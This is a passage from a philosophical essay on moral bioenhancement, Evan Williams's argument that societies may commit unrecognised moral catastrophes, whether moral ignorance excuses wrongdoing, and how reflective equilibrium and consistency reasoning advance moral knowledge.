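Persson and Savulescu reply that a drug that strengthens someone's sympathy does not take away her freedom, whichever of two views of free choice is right. If a choice can be free even though earlier causes determine it, then a person who does right because the drug made her more sympathetic is as free as someone who is naturally kind. If free choices are not fully determined by anything, then no drug could fully determine them either. The reply works fairly well for a treatment that merely strengthens a motive, much as a good upbringing does.

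Persson and Savulescu have also defended a more drastic idea, though only as a thought experiment. Their "God Machine" is a computer that reads everybody's mind and changes a person's decision the moment she is about to commit murder, torture or rape. Most people would never notice it. Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who decides for her own reasons not to kill does so freely, even if the machine would otherwise have stopped her, and that the victims' lives matter more than the killers' freedom. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) compares such a person to a citizen whose passport the authorities have secretly cancelled. The citizen has lost the freedom to travel, even if she never tries to leave the country.

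Harris also accuses them of changing their position. In 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would cause a catastrophe, but they now speak of improving motivation. They acknowledge that the machine is not moral enhancement, because it blocks bad acts without improving anybody's motives. A treatment mild enough to leave people free to do wrong will leave some who do, and by their own argument, a very few are enough to cause a catastrophe. A mild treatment could still help, though. If it halved everyone's chance of causing a catastrophe, the 63 per cent risk in the example would drop to 39 per cent.

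### What the drugs have done so far

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas defines the term as a change that one can reasonably expect to give a person better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. Since philosophers disagree about which motives are best, he suggests weakening those that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as an aversion to certain races or an impulse to violence. Harris doubts that any drug could be so selective. It might also dull strong aversions that people need, such as an aversion to someone who tortures those they love.

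The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld et al., 2005), men took a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then could send money to an anonymous partner who could keep it all. Of the 29 men given oxytocin, 13 sent the full amount, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck et al., 2020) tested 677 people and found no overall effect on trust.

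Even if oxytocin increases sympathy, it may do so only within a person's own group. Persson and Savulescu report experiments in which people had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. A drug with this effect would strengthen the bias that Persson and Savulescu hope to overcome.

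Another problem is that a drug may strengthen one moral disposition at the expense of another. *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior Through Effects on Harm Aversion* (Crockett et al., 2010) describes giving healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The volunteers became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several in emotionally vivid cases, which a utilitarian might count as a step backwards. They also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money, where a rejection would have cost the person making the offer. So the drug seems to have made them more reluctant to do harm but also more tolerant of unfairness. Persson and Savulescu take altruism and a sense of justice to be the two central moral dispositions, and citalopram may have strengthened the first while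 weakening the second.

Propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, comes closer to what Douglas had in mind. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues found in 2012 that it reduced a measure of unconscious racial bias, but that is very different from measuring how people treat one another. All these experiments tested brief effects in ordinary volunteers with little at stake, so we can learn almost nothing from them about someone who wants to release a virus. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2017 that it was too early to judge the prospects of moral bioenhancement, and they had admitted in their book that people might never find a sufficiently precise method.

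### The science that enhancement needs

The 2008 article warned against drugs or genetic changes that make people cleverer, because they would speed up science. In *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton objects that nobody will find out how to make people more moral without scientific progress, even though that progress also gives malicious people better weapons.

Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a gain that would be small because our quality of life is already high. As Fenton says, quality of life is not high for people who live with disease or crop failure. Cleverer scientists might also prevent a catastrophe, for example by finding a way to reverse climate change. Harris adds that while everyone waits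 for moral enhancement, people go on dying from causes that faster research could have prevented.

Persson and Savulescu say they never recommended stopping science and had called its progress bad only "in one respect". They would let research continue, with help from cognitive enhancement, and direct some of it towards moral enhancement. Their position is consistent, but it means that destructive power will keep growing during the search for moral enhancement, and they concede that the search may take too long.

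Emma Gordon and Viola Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose getting round this by giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective treatment, anyone else would have to take it before receiving cognitive enhancement. The plan would limit the number of enhanced people in the meantime, but it relies on the researchers being trustworthy. A better understanding of how to alter people's motives could also be dangerous in itself.

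Perhaps cognitive and moral enhancement are not separate. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue that thinking well includes wisdom, which is partly a moral good, so enhancing someone's mind in the full sense also makes her morally better. But that follows from a broad definition of cognitive enhancement. A pill that improved memory and concentration would help a bioterrorist study even if it didn't make him wiser.

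### Who would take it, and who would run it?

Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are presumably the least likely to volunteer for it. In *The Epidemiology of Moral Bioenhancement*, Gibson (2020) notes that they have moved away from this view in later work. Gibson also suggests that compulsion may be unnecessary. If bad behaviour spreads from person to person like an infection, enough volunteers might protect everyone else, as enough vaccinated people do.

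That may be true of corruption or street violence, but a lone attacker with a virus can do harm without anyone imitating him. By the formula, the annual risk would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent if nine in ten of the million capable people took a perfect treatment and the refusers were no more dangerous than the rest. But if all the dangerous people were among the refusers, the risk would not fall at all.

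Compulsory enhancement has problems of its own. Gibson reports the philosopher Vojin Rakić's objection that it would deprive people of something essential to being human, and would therefore be a kind of ultimate harm itself. Robert Sparrow (2014), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, is more concerned that those who administered the treatment would dominate those who received it, and he thinks people are much more likely to use such a technology for ill than for good.

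Alexander Andersson, then a master's student in Gothenburg, approached a similar problem from another direction in a 2014 blog post, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, which asks who would design the programme. If human beings are too morally deficient to deal with their present problems, so are the people who would write its rules and run its institutions. But if human beings are good enough to be trusted with it, perhaps nobody needs the treatment. Russell's physiologists faced much the same circularity ninety years earlier.

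One reader, Owen Schaefer, replied in the comments that the problem is less circular than it looks. People may usually judge well but occasionally fail catastrophically, and if so, they can use their generally reliable judgement to guard against those failures. Flawed parents and teachers do sometimes raise children who are better than they are. Andersson accepted that moral education has the same circularity but thought it the less risky of the two. He has a point, because people can ignore bad teaching more easily than the effects of a bad drug.

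### Harm without malice

In *An Unfit Future*, Lewis Coyne (2018) grants for the sake of argument that moral enhancement would work, but criticises it using the philosophy of Hans Jonas. He thinks Persson and Savulescu underestimate what is at stake in letting some people redesign the motives of others. John-Stewart Gordon had argued that Jonas's theory of responsibility could justify a state programme of moral enhancement, but Coyne replies that Jonas's essays on bioethics rule out such a programme.

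Coyne also argues that they misunderstand the danger, because technology is not a neutral tool that does harm only when people misuse it. This makes better motives a less obvious remedy. The likelihood that a state will use its nuclear weapons depends on the military systems around them as well as on the character of whoever is in charge. Environmental damage often involves no misuse. Coyne observes that he rarely sees the harm his way of life does, because the factories pollute somewhere else and his rubbish goes to a distant landfill.

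Persson and Savulescu can reply that their account covers this too, since it explains why people who wear away a lawn together don't feel responsible for it. They would say stronger altruism would make people care more about such harms. But caring more helps only people who already understand what they are doing. A kinder director would still need the toxicology report, and someone would still have to tell her that the foreigners downstream count morally.

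## How a society can do grave wrong without knowing it

A colleague can correct the director who thinks foreigners don't matter only if the colleague knows better. In a society where everybody shares her view, she can poison people and still have general approval. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that nearly all human societies have been in a similar position, and that ours probably is too.

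Williams calls wrongdoing a "moral catastrophe" if it meets three conditions. It must be serious, closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large-scale, so a single wrongful execution does not count. And many members of society must share responsibility for it. American slavery meets the third condition because people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced. The Holocaust meets it because many Germans who killed nobody supported the Nazis out of patriotism or for economic reasons. People can commit a moral catastrophe knowingly, but Williams is interested in the ones they fail to recognise.

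### The record of past societies

Williams first argues by induction from history. He challenges readers to name one society, other than their own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, start needless wars or exploit foreigners, and routinely torture prisoners. He doubts that there is one. He admits that he is no historian, but he finds it hard to believe that all the crusaders, inquisitors and colonisers who talked of justice and honour were pretending. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have believed that they had the right values, and our grounds for confidence are much the same as theirs.

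Williams doubts that his generation is the one that gets everything right, though some generation eventually might. He argues that the parents of such a generation would probably have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up taking racial segregation for granted.

*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument in numbered premises and finds the assumption that the present resembles the past weaker than the claim about past societies. One reason to doubt the assumption is that societies may correct their worst errors first. If so, it is easier to believe that we are still wrong about something than that we are wrong on the scale of slavery, though segregation is recent enough to make an error on that scale hard to dismiss.

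The claim about the past relies on our own moral views to condemn earlier societies, even though Williams concludes that those views are probably badly wrong somewhere. This looks a little odd too, but it does not help anyone who wants to reject his conclusion. Either we are right to condemn slavery and torture, and past societies had enormous blind spots, or we are wrong, and we have one ourselves.

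### Fifteen ways to be wrong

Williams's second argument relies on the number of ways to be wrong, not on history. Even if all your political causes triumphed and society became exactly what you think it should be, it could still be catastrophically wrong. You might be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, how binding promises are, how severely to punish criminals, or how much you owe to the poor abroad and to later generations.

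On many of these questions, a society can err in either direction. If a human fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter morally, about a million women a year upend their lives by continuing accidental pregnancies, presumably because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

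A society may also be wrong about questions nobody has raised. In a footnote, Williams imagines that each human brain contains a second consciousness, which has spent its whole life taking orders from the first.

Suppose you are 95 per cent confident in each of 15 practices, meaning confident that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the possible errors are independent, so that making one does not change the chance of making another, your confidence that none of the 15 is catastrophic should be:

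0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

You should then think it more likely than not, at 54 per cent, that at least one of them is a moral catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If no two of them could occur together, their chances would add up to 75 per cent, and your confidence in the whole set would fall to 25 per cent. If they always occurred together, you would have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about everything, and otherwise you would be wrong about nothing.

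Williams considers only errors that exclude one another, and they are part of why he calls his figure of 46 per cent conservative. We can't, for example, be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But such errors exclude one another only in pairs, and a mistake about prisons does not rule out one about how we treat pigs. With seven such pairs and one error left over, the figure falls only to about 45 per cent.

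Errors that go together probably matter more. A society that is wrong about who counts morally will tend to go wrong about war, punishment and labour as well, as the Romans did. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that our moral thinking is basically sound. If it is, each practice has a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and if it isn't, each has a 41 per cent chance. The overall chance for each practice is still 5 per cent, but our confidence that none of the 15 is catastrophic rises to about 77 per cent.

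This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 (15 × 0.05) whether or not errors go together. When they do, a society is more likely to avoid them all, but if it fails, it is likely to commit several at once.

The 5 per cent is only illustrative. If the chance of being wrong about each practice were 1 per cent, and the errors were independent, we could be 86 per cent confident of being right about all 15. Williams thinks that a full list would be far longer than 15 items and that the chance of error for some would be much higher than 5 per cent. He is probably right about the length of the list, but nobody has a good way of measuring the chances, so his argument is a poor basis for any particular figure. It is still a good reason to take the possibility of a moral catastrophe seriously.

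### Could such a catastrophe be impossible?

Williams says we can escape this reasoning only by finding a systematic reason why moral catastrophes cannot happen, and moral anti-realism may seem to provide one. One reader of a blog post that restates Williams's argument under the same title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, replied that people a century from now may well condemn us, but "there's no one true reference frame". Williams makes little attempt to persuade relativists, and says he is writing mainly for his fellow moral realists.

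Several views of morality allow that a society can do grave wrong without knowing it. Constructivists think a society can be wrong about which principles people would accept on fair terms, so it can commit a catastrophe unknowingly. Even a relativist can say that a society violates its own code because it has the facts wrong. For example, a people who condemn cruelty would be violating their code if the animals they boil alive turned out to feel pain. Only the view that a society's practices are right simply because it approves of them rules this out, and anyone who holds that view must also say that Nazi Germany's practices were right. Giving the view an even chance of being true only halves the risk, from 54 per cent to 27.

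Another possible escape is to say that moral truths exist but innocent mistakes are not wrongs. On this view, which Williams attributes to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, morality never condemns people for neglecting a duty they could not have discovered from the information available to them. Williams replies with the example of Nazis who sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but he thinks their lives were still spectacular moral failures. He thinks it makes little difference whether such a person made a moral error, such as believing that Jews deserved death for rejecting Jesus, or a factual one, such as believing that Jews were conspiring to overthrow civilisation.

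This reply will not persuade people who hold the opposing view, because it relies on the intuition they reject. But their view makes less practical difference than it seems. If our society is innocently doing something dreadful to millions of people, those people urgently need us to find out, whether or not we call it wrongdoing.

### False facts and false values

Decent people can take part in a great wrong because they believe something false about its victims. In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes a mother who discourages her daughter from abstract subjects because a reputable doctor has told her that studying them could ruin the girl's chances of having children. The mother's values may be perfectly good, since she wants her daughter to have the life she thinks the girl will want.

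Many factual beliefs of this kind are less innocent. Arpaly points out that some people defend violence against gay people by calling homosexuality a disease, although they don't normally attack the sick. If they gave up the belief, they would soon find another pretext. She also describes Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community and has never had the chance to discuss science or philosophy with a woman. He can honestly believe that women are worse at abstract thought. If he still believes it after meeting female professors at a modern university, he is prejudiced.

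Solomon's village kept him from meeting the women who would have proved him wrong, and an oppressive institution can do the same to a whole class of people. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), observes that slavery limited what Greek aristocrats could learn about the people they enslaved. Aristotle would never have worked beside slaves and probably knew few of them well. A society can also deny people education and then treat the resulting ignorance as evidence of their inferiority.

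A society can also have the facts right and do terrible things because its values are wrong. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett discusses the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who ran the concentration camps. Himmler told SS generals that the hard part was to exterminate the Jews and still remain "decent fellows". He thought his men should keep their human sympathies but act against them, and he spoke of the killing as a great burden he had to bear. Bennett concludes that Himmler had a morality, though a sick and wicked one, and that it defeated his sympathies. Bennett thinks the same struggle must have gone on in some of the churchmen who ordered the torture of heretics.

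In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn has the opposite struggle. He is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery when his conscience tells him that he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Bennett notices that all of Huck's reasons favor betraying Jim. Only a feeling stops him, and he is ashamed of giving in to it. It never occurs to him that his principles might be wrong, so he decides to stop bothering about morality and do whatever comes handiest.

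Huck's case suggests that people can sometimes learn from their sympathies that their principles are mistaken. Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the sight of men dying in the First World War destroyed his belief that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Sympathy can also mislead, as when a mother who pities her frightened child keeps the doctor away. But Himmler's case casts doubt on the hope, shared by Persson and Savulescu, that stronger sympathy will make people safer. Someone who overcomes his pity on principle may take the strength of that pity as proof of his virtue.

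Bennett could not say which of his principles were bad, because anyone who sincerely calls a principle bad has already stopped accepting it. Similarly, nobody can coherently say, "I believe this, but it is false." Yet Bennett did not doubt that some of his beliefs were false, or that his morality could be improved. Williams's second argument has the same structure, since people can have confidence in each of their practices and still expect to be wrong about one of them.

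### Choosing not to find out

Some people don't know they are doing wrong because they would rather not know. Suppose the pesticide director tells her laboratory to cancel the five-year soil test, because a bad result would oblige her to stop the sale. When the villagers fall ill, she can truthfully say she didn't know the pesticide would harm them.

In a 1994 article, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams called this affected ignorance. Benson quotes her description of it as "a choice not to know something that is morally important", which the person could otherwise easily know. Jan Willem Wieland traces the idea back at least as far as Thomas Aquinas. Moody-Adams uses it against the excuse that people could not have known better because of their culture. She argues that a culture acts only through the people who carry it on, and that those who benefit from a practice have good reason not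 to look at it closely. Their failure to see that it is wrong therefore does not show that they were unable to see it. She also thinks the excuse lets people take too kind a view of their own heritage.

Benson agrees that people have used culture as an excuse far too freely, but he gives two examples that affected ignorance does not explain well. Aristotle had every reason not to examine slavery, but he examined it, knew of moral objections to it, and still concluded that some people were slaves by nature. A Greek slave might have accepted that slavery was necessary and reasonable, though it wronged him. His upbringing had taught him to think of himself as another person's equipment, and he had no way of seeing slavery as an arrangement that people had made and could change. Benson thinks it would be unfair to expect him to work out that slavery was wrong, even if he somehow could have.

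The slave is a stronger example than Aristotle, since a clever man can examine a question and still be looking for a comfortable answer. The slave too had reasons not to question slavery, since doing so would have gained him little and he may have been better off than most women. But as one of its victims, he is less likely to have chosen not to see that it was wrong.

Some people avoid the truth without ever deciding to. They fall between the director who cancels the test and the slave who cannot imagine the question. *Knowing Better* argues that much motivated ignorance is of this kind, with white people's ignorance about race as the main example. People who are ignorant in this way are still to blame if the facts are ordinarily easy to know, because they keep their advantages at the expense of those they harm. *You Oughta Know* deals with more deliberate avoidance. Some people realise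 that they would feel moved to act if they knew certain facts, so they avoid those facts. Except in unusual cases, that choice is wrong in itself. These people already have decent motives, and they stay ignorant to avoid acting on them. Slaveholders' letters and diaries contain evidence of how far such self-deception can go.

### Does moral ignorance excuse?

If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she reasonably mistakes it for sugar, hardly anyone would blame her. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows all the facts, but does not know he is acting wrongly, has the same excuse.

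Gideon Rosen thinks that people who do wrong unknowingly are often not to blame. His notes for a paper, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), start with Ed, who strays onto private land. If Ed watched carefully for signs and somehow missed them, he is not to blame, even though he could have learned the truth from the municipal records. The same would be true if somebody had put a map in his backpack without telling him. Ed's blame depends on whether he was at fault for not knowing, which is different from whether he could have known.

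Rosen then considers a Sumerian lord who buys and sells people captured in battle. Nobody in the lord's world has ever objected to slavery in principle, so he would have to be a moral genius to discover that it is wrong. Any rational mind may be able to discover moral truths, but the same was true of Fermat's last theorem, and we do not blame earlier mathematicians for failing to prove it. Rosen concludes that the lord does wrong but is not to blame. Thomas Jefferson does not have this excuse, because he knew the arguments against slavery.

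Rosen later turned this into a more general argument, which Harman sets out in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). People who do wrong without knowing it are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance. They are to blame for their ignorance only if they earlier neglected to do something, such as asking a question or stopping to think. If they didn't know they should have done that either, we have to look further back. So people are never to blame for anything unless they knowingly did wrong at some point. Zimmerman had made a similar argument in 1997. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, many of the people who carried out history's worst practices were blameless.

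Harman first objects that being unsure is no excuse. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that a white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway, she doesn't know she is poisoning him, but she is plainly to blame. So ignorance excuses people, at best, only when they falsely believe that what they are doing is permissible.

Harman also argues that even a false moral belief does not excuse wrongdoing. A man from a Mafia family sincerely believes that he owes nothing to outsiders, and he kills a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for protection. He may have thought about morality as much as anybody does and listened to people who disagree with him. Harman thinks he is still to blame, because people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. She suggests that someone who fails in this duty usually cares too little about what matters, in this case the shopkeeper's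 life. If his upbringing made him like that, his bad luck has made him a worse person.

This is convincing about the Mafia, but less so about harder questions. In a later essay, *Ethics Is Hard! What Follows?* (2019), Harman stresses that smart, thoughtful people trying to live morally still go wrong, for example about what they owe to strangers or animals. If the questions are so hard, a wrong answer is weak evidence of a lack of concern. In *What's Special about Moral Ignorance?* (2017), Wieland challenges both ideas he finds behind her view, that morally ignorant people always lack good will and that the moral truth is always accessible.

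Arpaly accepts that moral ignorance can be honest. Kant thought masturbation worse than suicide, and it is hard to see what he or most other people had to gain from condemning it. They had learned that it was wrong and never heard anyone doubt it. But she argues that even honest moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing. Honest ignorance of fact cancels credit as well as blame. If I give you vitamins believing they are poison, I deserve no credit for improving your health. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck Finn would deserve no credit for saving Jim, because he thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks he does deserve credit, since he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognise it as a moral reason.

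She reports that Zimmerman accepts the consequence and even holds that Huck is blameworthy, which most people will find hard to believe. One could instead reject the symmetry between blame and credit. Rosen excuses the Sumerian lord because it would be unreasonable to expect him to know better. That reason concerns fairness to the accused, so it doesn't carry over to praising Huck, which isn't unfair to anyone.

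The dispute affects whether an unrecognised wrong counts as a moral catastrophe, because Williams requires that many people share responsibility for it. If Rosen is right and "responsibility" means blame, slavery in Sumer may not qualify, though it was just as bad for the slaves, and Rosen and Harman agree that it was wrong. The dispute also matters to anyone who finds Williams persuasive. She is no longer sure that all her society's practices are permissible, so she has lost part of the excuse that a false belief might have given her. A host who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the powder was cyanide would be to blame for serving it. The host can leave the powder out, but with punishment or foreign wars every option may be seriously wrong. Harman allows that people may have an excuse when no option is clearly permissible. Williams advises speeding up intellectual progress and keeping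 society flexible enough to change.

### What power adds

To show what would happen if technical knowledge grew without moral wisdom, Williams asks readers to imagine Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. The Khan's moral errors would be the same, but he could act on them across the world. The same thought lies behind King's demand for moral growth in proportion to power, and a rough formula expresses it:

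expected wrong = chance of error × number affected × severity

Suppose a town imprisons 200 offenders of a certain class each year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that imprisoning them is wrong. The expected number of wrongful imprisonments is 0.05 × 200, or 10 a year. If a state adopts the same rule and imprisons 2,000 a year, the expected number rises to 100. To keep it at 10, the state would have to reduce its chance of error to 0.5 per cent.

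If ten towns decide separately and imprison 200 people each, the expected number of people wrongly imprisoned is also 100. But if the towns think independently, they are very unlikely to all be wrong, and those that get it right may shame the others. The state wrongly imprisons either all 2,000 people or none of them. So power that puts many people under a single judgement makes the worst outcome more likely, even when the expected number wronged stays the same.

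New powers also give a society more practices to be wrong about. For example, a society can make the wrong decision about altering its descendants' genes only once it is able to alter them. If the number of practices in Williams's example doubled from 15 to 30, with the same 5 per cent chance of error in each, the society's confidence that it was right about all of them would fall from 46 per cent to about 21. To keep that confidence at 46 per cent, it would have to halve its chance of error in each practice, even if its errors were no larger than before.

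The formula leaves out the good that powerful agents do. If benefits can make up for wrongs, and grow as fast as harms, greater power does not by itself turn a good policy into a bad one. But many people think that benefits cannot make up for at least the gravest wrongs, and that no amount of cheap cotton could make up for slavery. These people have more reason to want the chance of error to fall as power grows.

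The formula also leaves out how long an error lasts. A mistake that harms ten times as many people each year does no more harm in total if people discover and stop it ten times sooner. Large errors are sometimes easier to discover. If a pesticide poisons two hundred villagers, doctors may attribute the illness to bad luck, but if it poisons two hundred thousand, somebody will probably investigate.

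This is much less true when the error is about values, because people can see the harm and think it justified. Arpaly observes that people find it hard to stay angry about what they have come to expect. Her example is Vera, a vegan who thinks eating meat is seriously wrong but gets on happily with friends who eat it, because nearly everyone does. A common wrong may therefore provoke less anger than a rare one. It may also benefit more people, all of whom would prefer not to look into it. Those who gain power over others can often stop them from complaining. Power might also make people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments. Most Greek slaveholders saw nothing wrong, though they had many victims close by.

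## How argument is supposed to advance moral knowledge

Plato objected to the enslavement of Greeks but accepted the enslavement of foreigners. In the World Economic Forum's *What drives moral progress?*, the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein observes that almost anyone alive today could correct him by saying that everyone's life matters equally. Plato thought people made moral progress by reasoning, and Goldstein thinks he was at least partly right. David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and many psychologists now attribute most moral progress to emotions such as empathy.

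If Plato is right, moral understanding might keep pace with power, because people can write an argument down, check it and teach it. A society could then improve its moral views deliberately, without waiting for the kind of war Haldane describes.

### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Norman Daniels later developed. It starts with considered judgements, which are the verdicts a person reaches when she knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would yield those verdicts. Usually a principle that fits most of them conflicts with one or two, and she has to amend the principle or reject those verdicts. Each change may create a new conflict, so she repeats the process until her principles and judgements agree. Rawls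 called this state reflective equilibrium.

Someone who only made her existing opinions consistent with each other would reach what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels recommend a wide equilibrium, which requires her to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may revise any of her judgements in the process. Rawls called even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust a "provisional fixed point". He doubted that anyone could consider every possible principle and argument, so in practice people can only approach a wide equilibrium.

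### Working through the case of animals

Suppose a woman is sure that burning a cat for fun is wrong and that babies matter as much as adults. She also sees nothing wrong with eating bacon from a factory farm. She wants a principle that explains who counts morally.

She first tries the principle that only beings who can reason count. It permits the bacon, but it leaves out babies as well as cats. If she says instead that all human beings count and nothing else does, she protects the babies but not the cat. She could add that burning cats is wrong because it makes people cruel to one another, as Kant thought. But she believes burning a cat would be wrong even if the last person on Earth did it, because of what happens to the cat.

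So she turns to the philosopher James Rachels's principle that "it is wrong to cause pain unless there is a good enough reason". This rules out burning the cat and being cruel to the babies. But once she learns how factory-farmed pigs live, it also seems to rule out eating the bacon, since enjoying the taste is hardly a good enough reason for that much suffering.

She might give up bacon, or decide that a pig's pain matters less than she had assumed, though she would then have to explain why the cat's matters so much. She might also persuade herself that pigs don't suffer. Daniels makes this harder by requiring background beliefs to have some support of their own. If her only reason for thinking that pigs don't suffer is that eating bacon must be all right, the belief gives her no extra reason to eat it. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, cite studies suggesting that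 people who want to keep eating meat find reasons to believe that farm animals don't suffer.

Suppose she gives up bacon. Rachels's principle still leaves open whether a farmer may painlessly kill a contented pig. It doesn't forbid painlessly killing a hermit either, so she needs a separate principle about killing. Perhaps it is wrong to deprive a being of a future it would have valued, in which case she has to find out what sort of future a pig can value.

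Although she has not finished, she can now say what is wrong with the factory farm and apply the same reasoning to fish, or to a kind of farm that nobody has built yet. This is close to what Hills means by moral understanding, and it is the ability people need when they gain new powers.

Somebody else could start with the same three judgements and decide that she had been sentimental about cats. The method has no rule for how firm a judgement must be to justify rejecting a principle. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) remark that although philosophers often invoke the method, hardly anyone has tried to make it formally precise.

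### Consistency reasoning

People often change their minds without looking for a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a simpler procedure, which they call moral consistency reasoning. Someone who notices that she has judged two similar cases differently looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she can't find one, she gives up one of the judgements.

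Their example comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother admired him but thought they would have to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The family could see no relevant difference between Jan and Marius, and they decided to help Jan escape.

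When somebody does propose a difference between two cases, people can test it on a third. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you ought to save a child from drowning in a pond even if it ruins your clothes, you ought to give about what the clothes were worth to save a starving child abroad. A critic may answer that the starving child is far away, but few people think distance matters in itself. The critic may then say that plenty of others could help the starving child. Singer replies by imagining other people at the pond who do nothing. Most of us would still think you should save the child.

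However, consistency does not settle which judgement to give up. The mother could have concluded that the family in Oslo ought to hand over Marius. A similar problem appears in experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most participants think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing someone in front of it. Participants who consider the pushing case first are more likely to condemn diverting the trolley as well. Kumar and May suggest that these participants are reasoning consistently, and that may be right. But if so, which judgement they kept depended partly on the order of the questions, which has nothing to do with morality.

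The procedure is more trustworthy when one judgement is much firmer than the other, as the mother's judgement about her own son was. Even then, it can be no more reliable than the firmer judgement.

### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. He accepted that evolution had given people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live together also have to defend their conduct to one another, and "because it suits me" will not persuade anyone else. They have to offer reasons the rest of the group can accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Once they are used to thinking this way, they can see that their group is only one among many, and the same reasoning leads them to extend their concern to other groups and eventually to every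 being that can feel. Singer compared starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Mathematics has developed in much the same way. People who learned to count for practical purposes went on to prove theorems about prime numbers.

The pesticide director from the earlier sections could try to stop the escalator at the national border by saying that everyone should care only about their own compatriots, and accepting that a foreign company may therefore poison her river. Her rule applies equally to everybody, so she is consistent. To answer her, Singer needs the further claim that people don't count for more just because they belong to one's own group. He can say that hardly anyone would accept her rule as its victim, but this reply works best against people who might actually become victims. A weak country has an obvious reason to reject a rule that lets nations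 poison one another, while a country too strong for anyone to poison can accept it without risk to itself. As people gain power, they may therefore feel less pressure to take this kind of argument seriously.

Derek Parfit was hopeful about moral argument for a different reason. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work. He allowed that the Buddha, Confucius and a few Greeks and Romans might have done so, but thought that many people began studying the subject systematically only around 1960. He called it "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences. Because nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree about ethics, as in mathematics, he thought it was not irrational to have high hopes.

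Parfit's dates can be disputed, since religious philosophers have also produced arguments that do not depend on God. But if he is roughly right, the lack of agreement so far is only weak evidence that agreement is impossible. It would also mean that the systematic study of non-religious ethics began after the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

### What happened when students studied meat ethics

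Moral argument could improve people's beliefs without changing their conduct. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reviewed the direct evidence on university ethics teaching and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect on behavior, but Schwitzgebel thought there was too little research to draw any conclusion.

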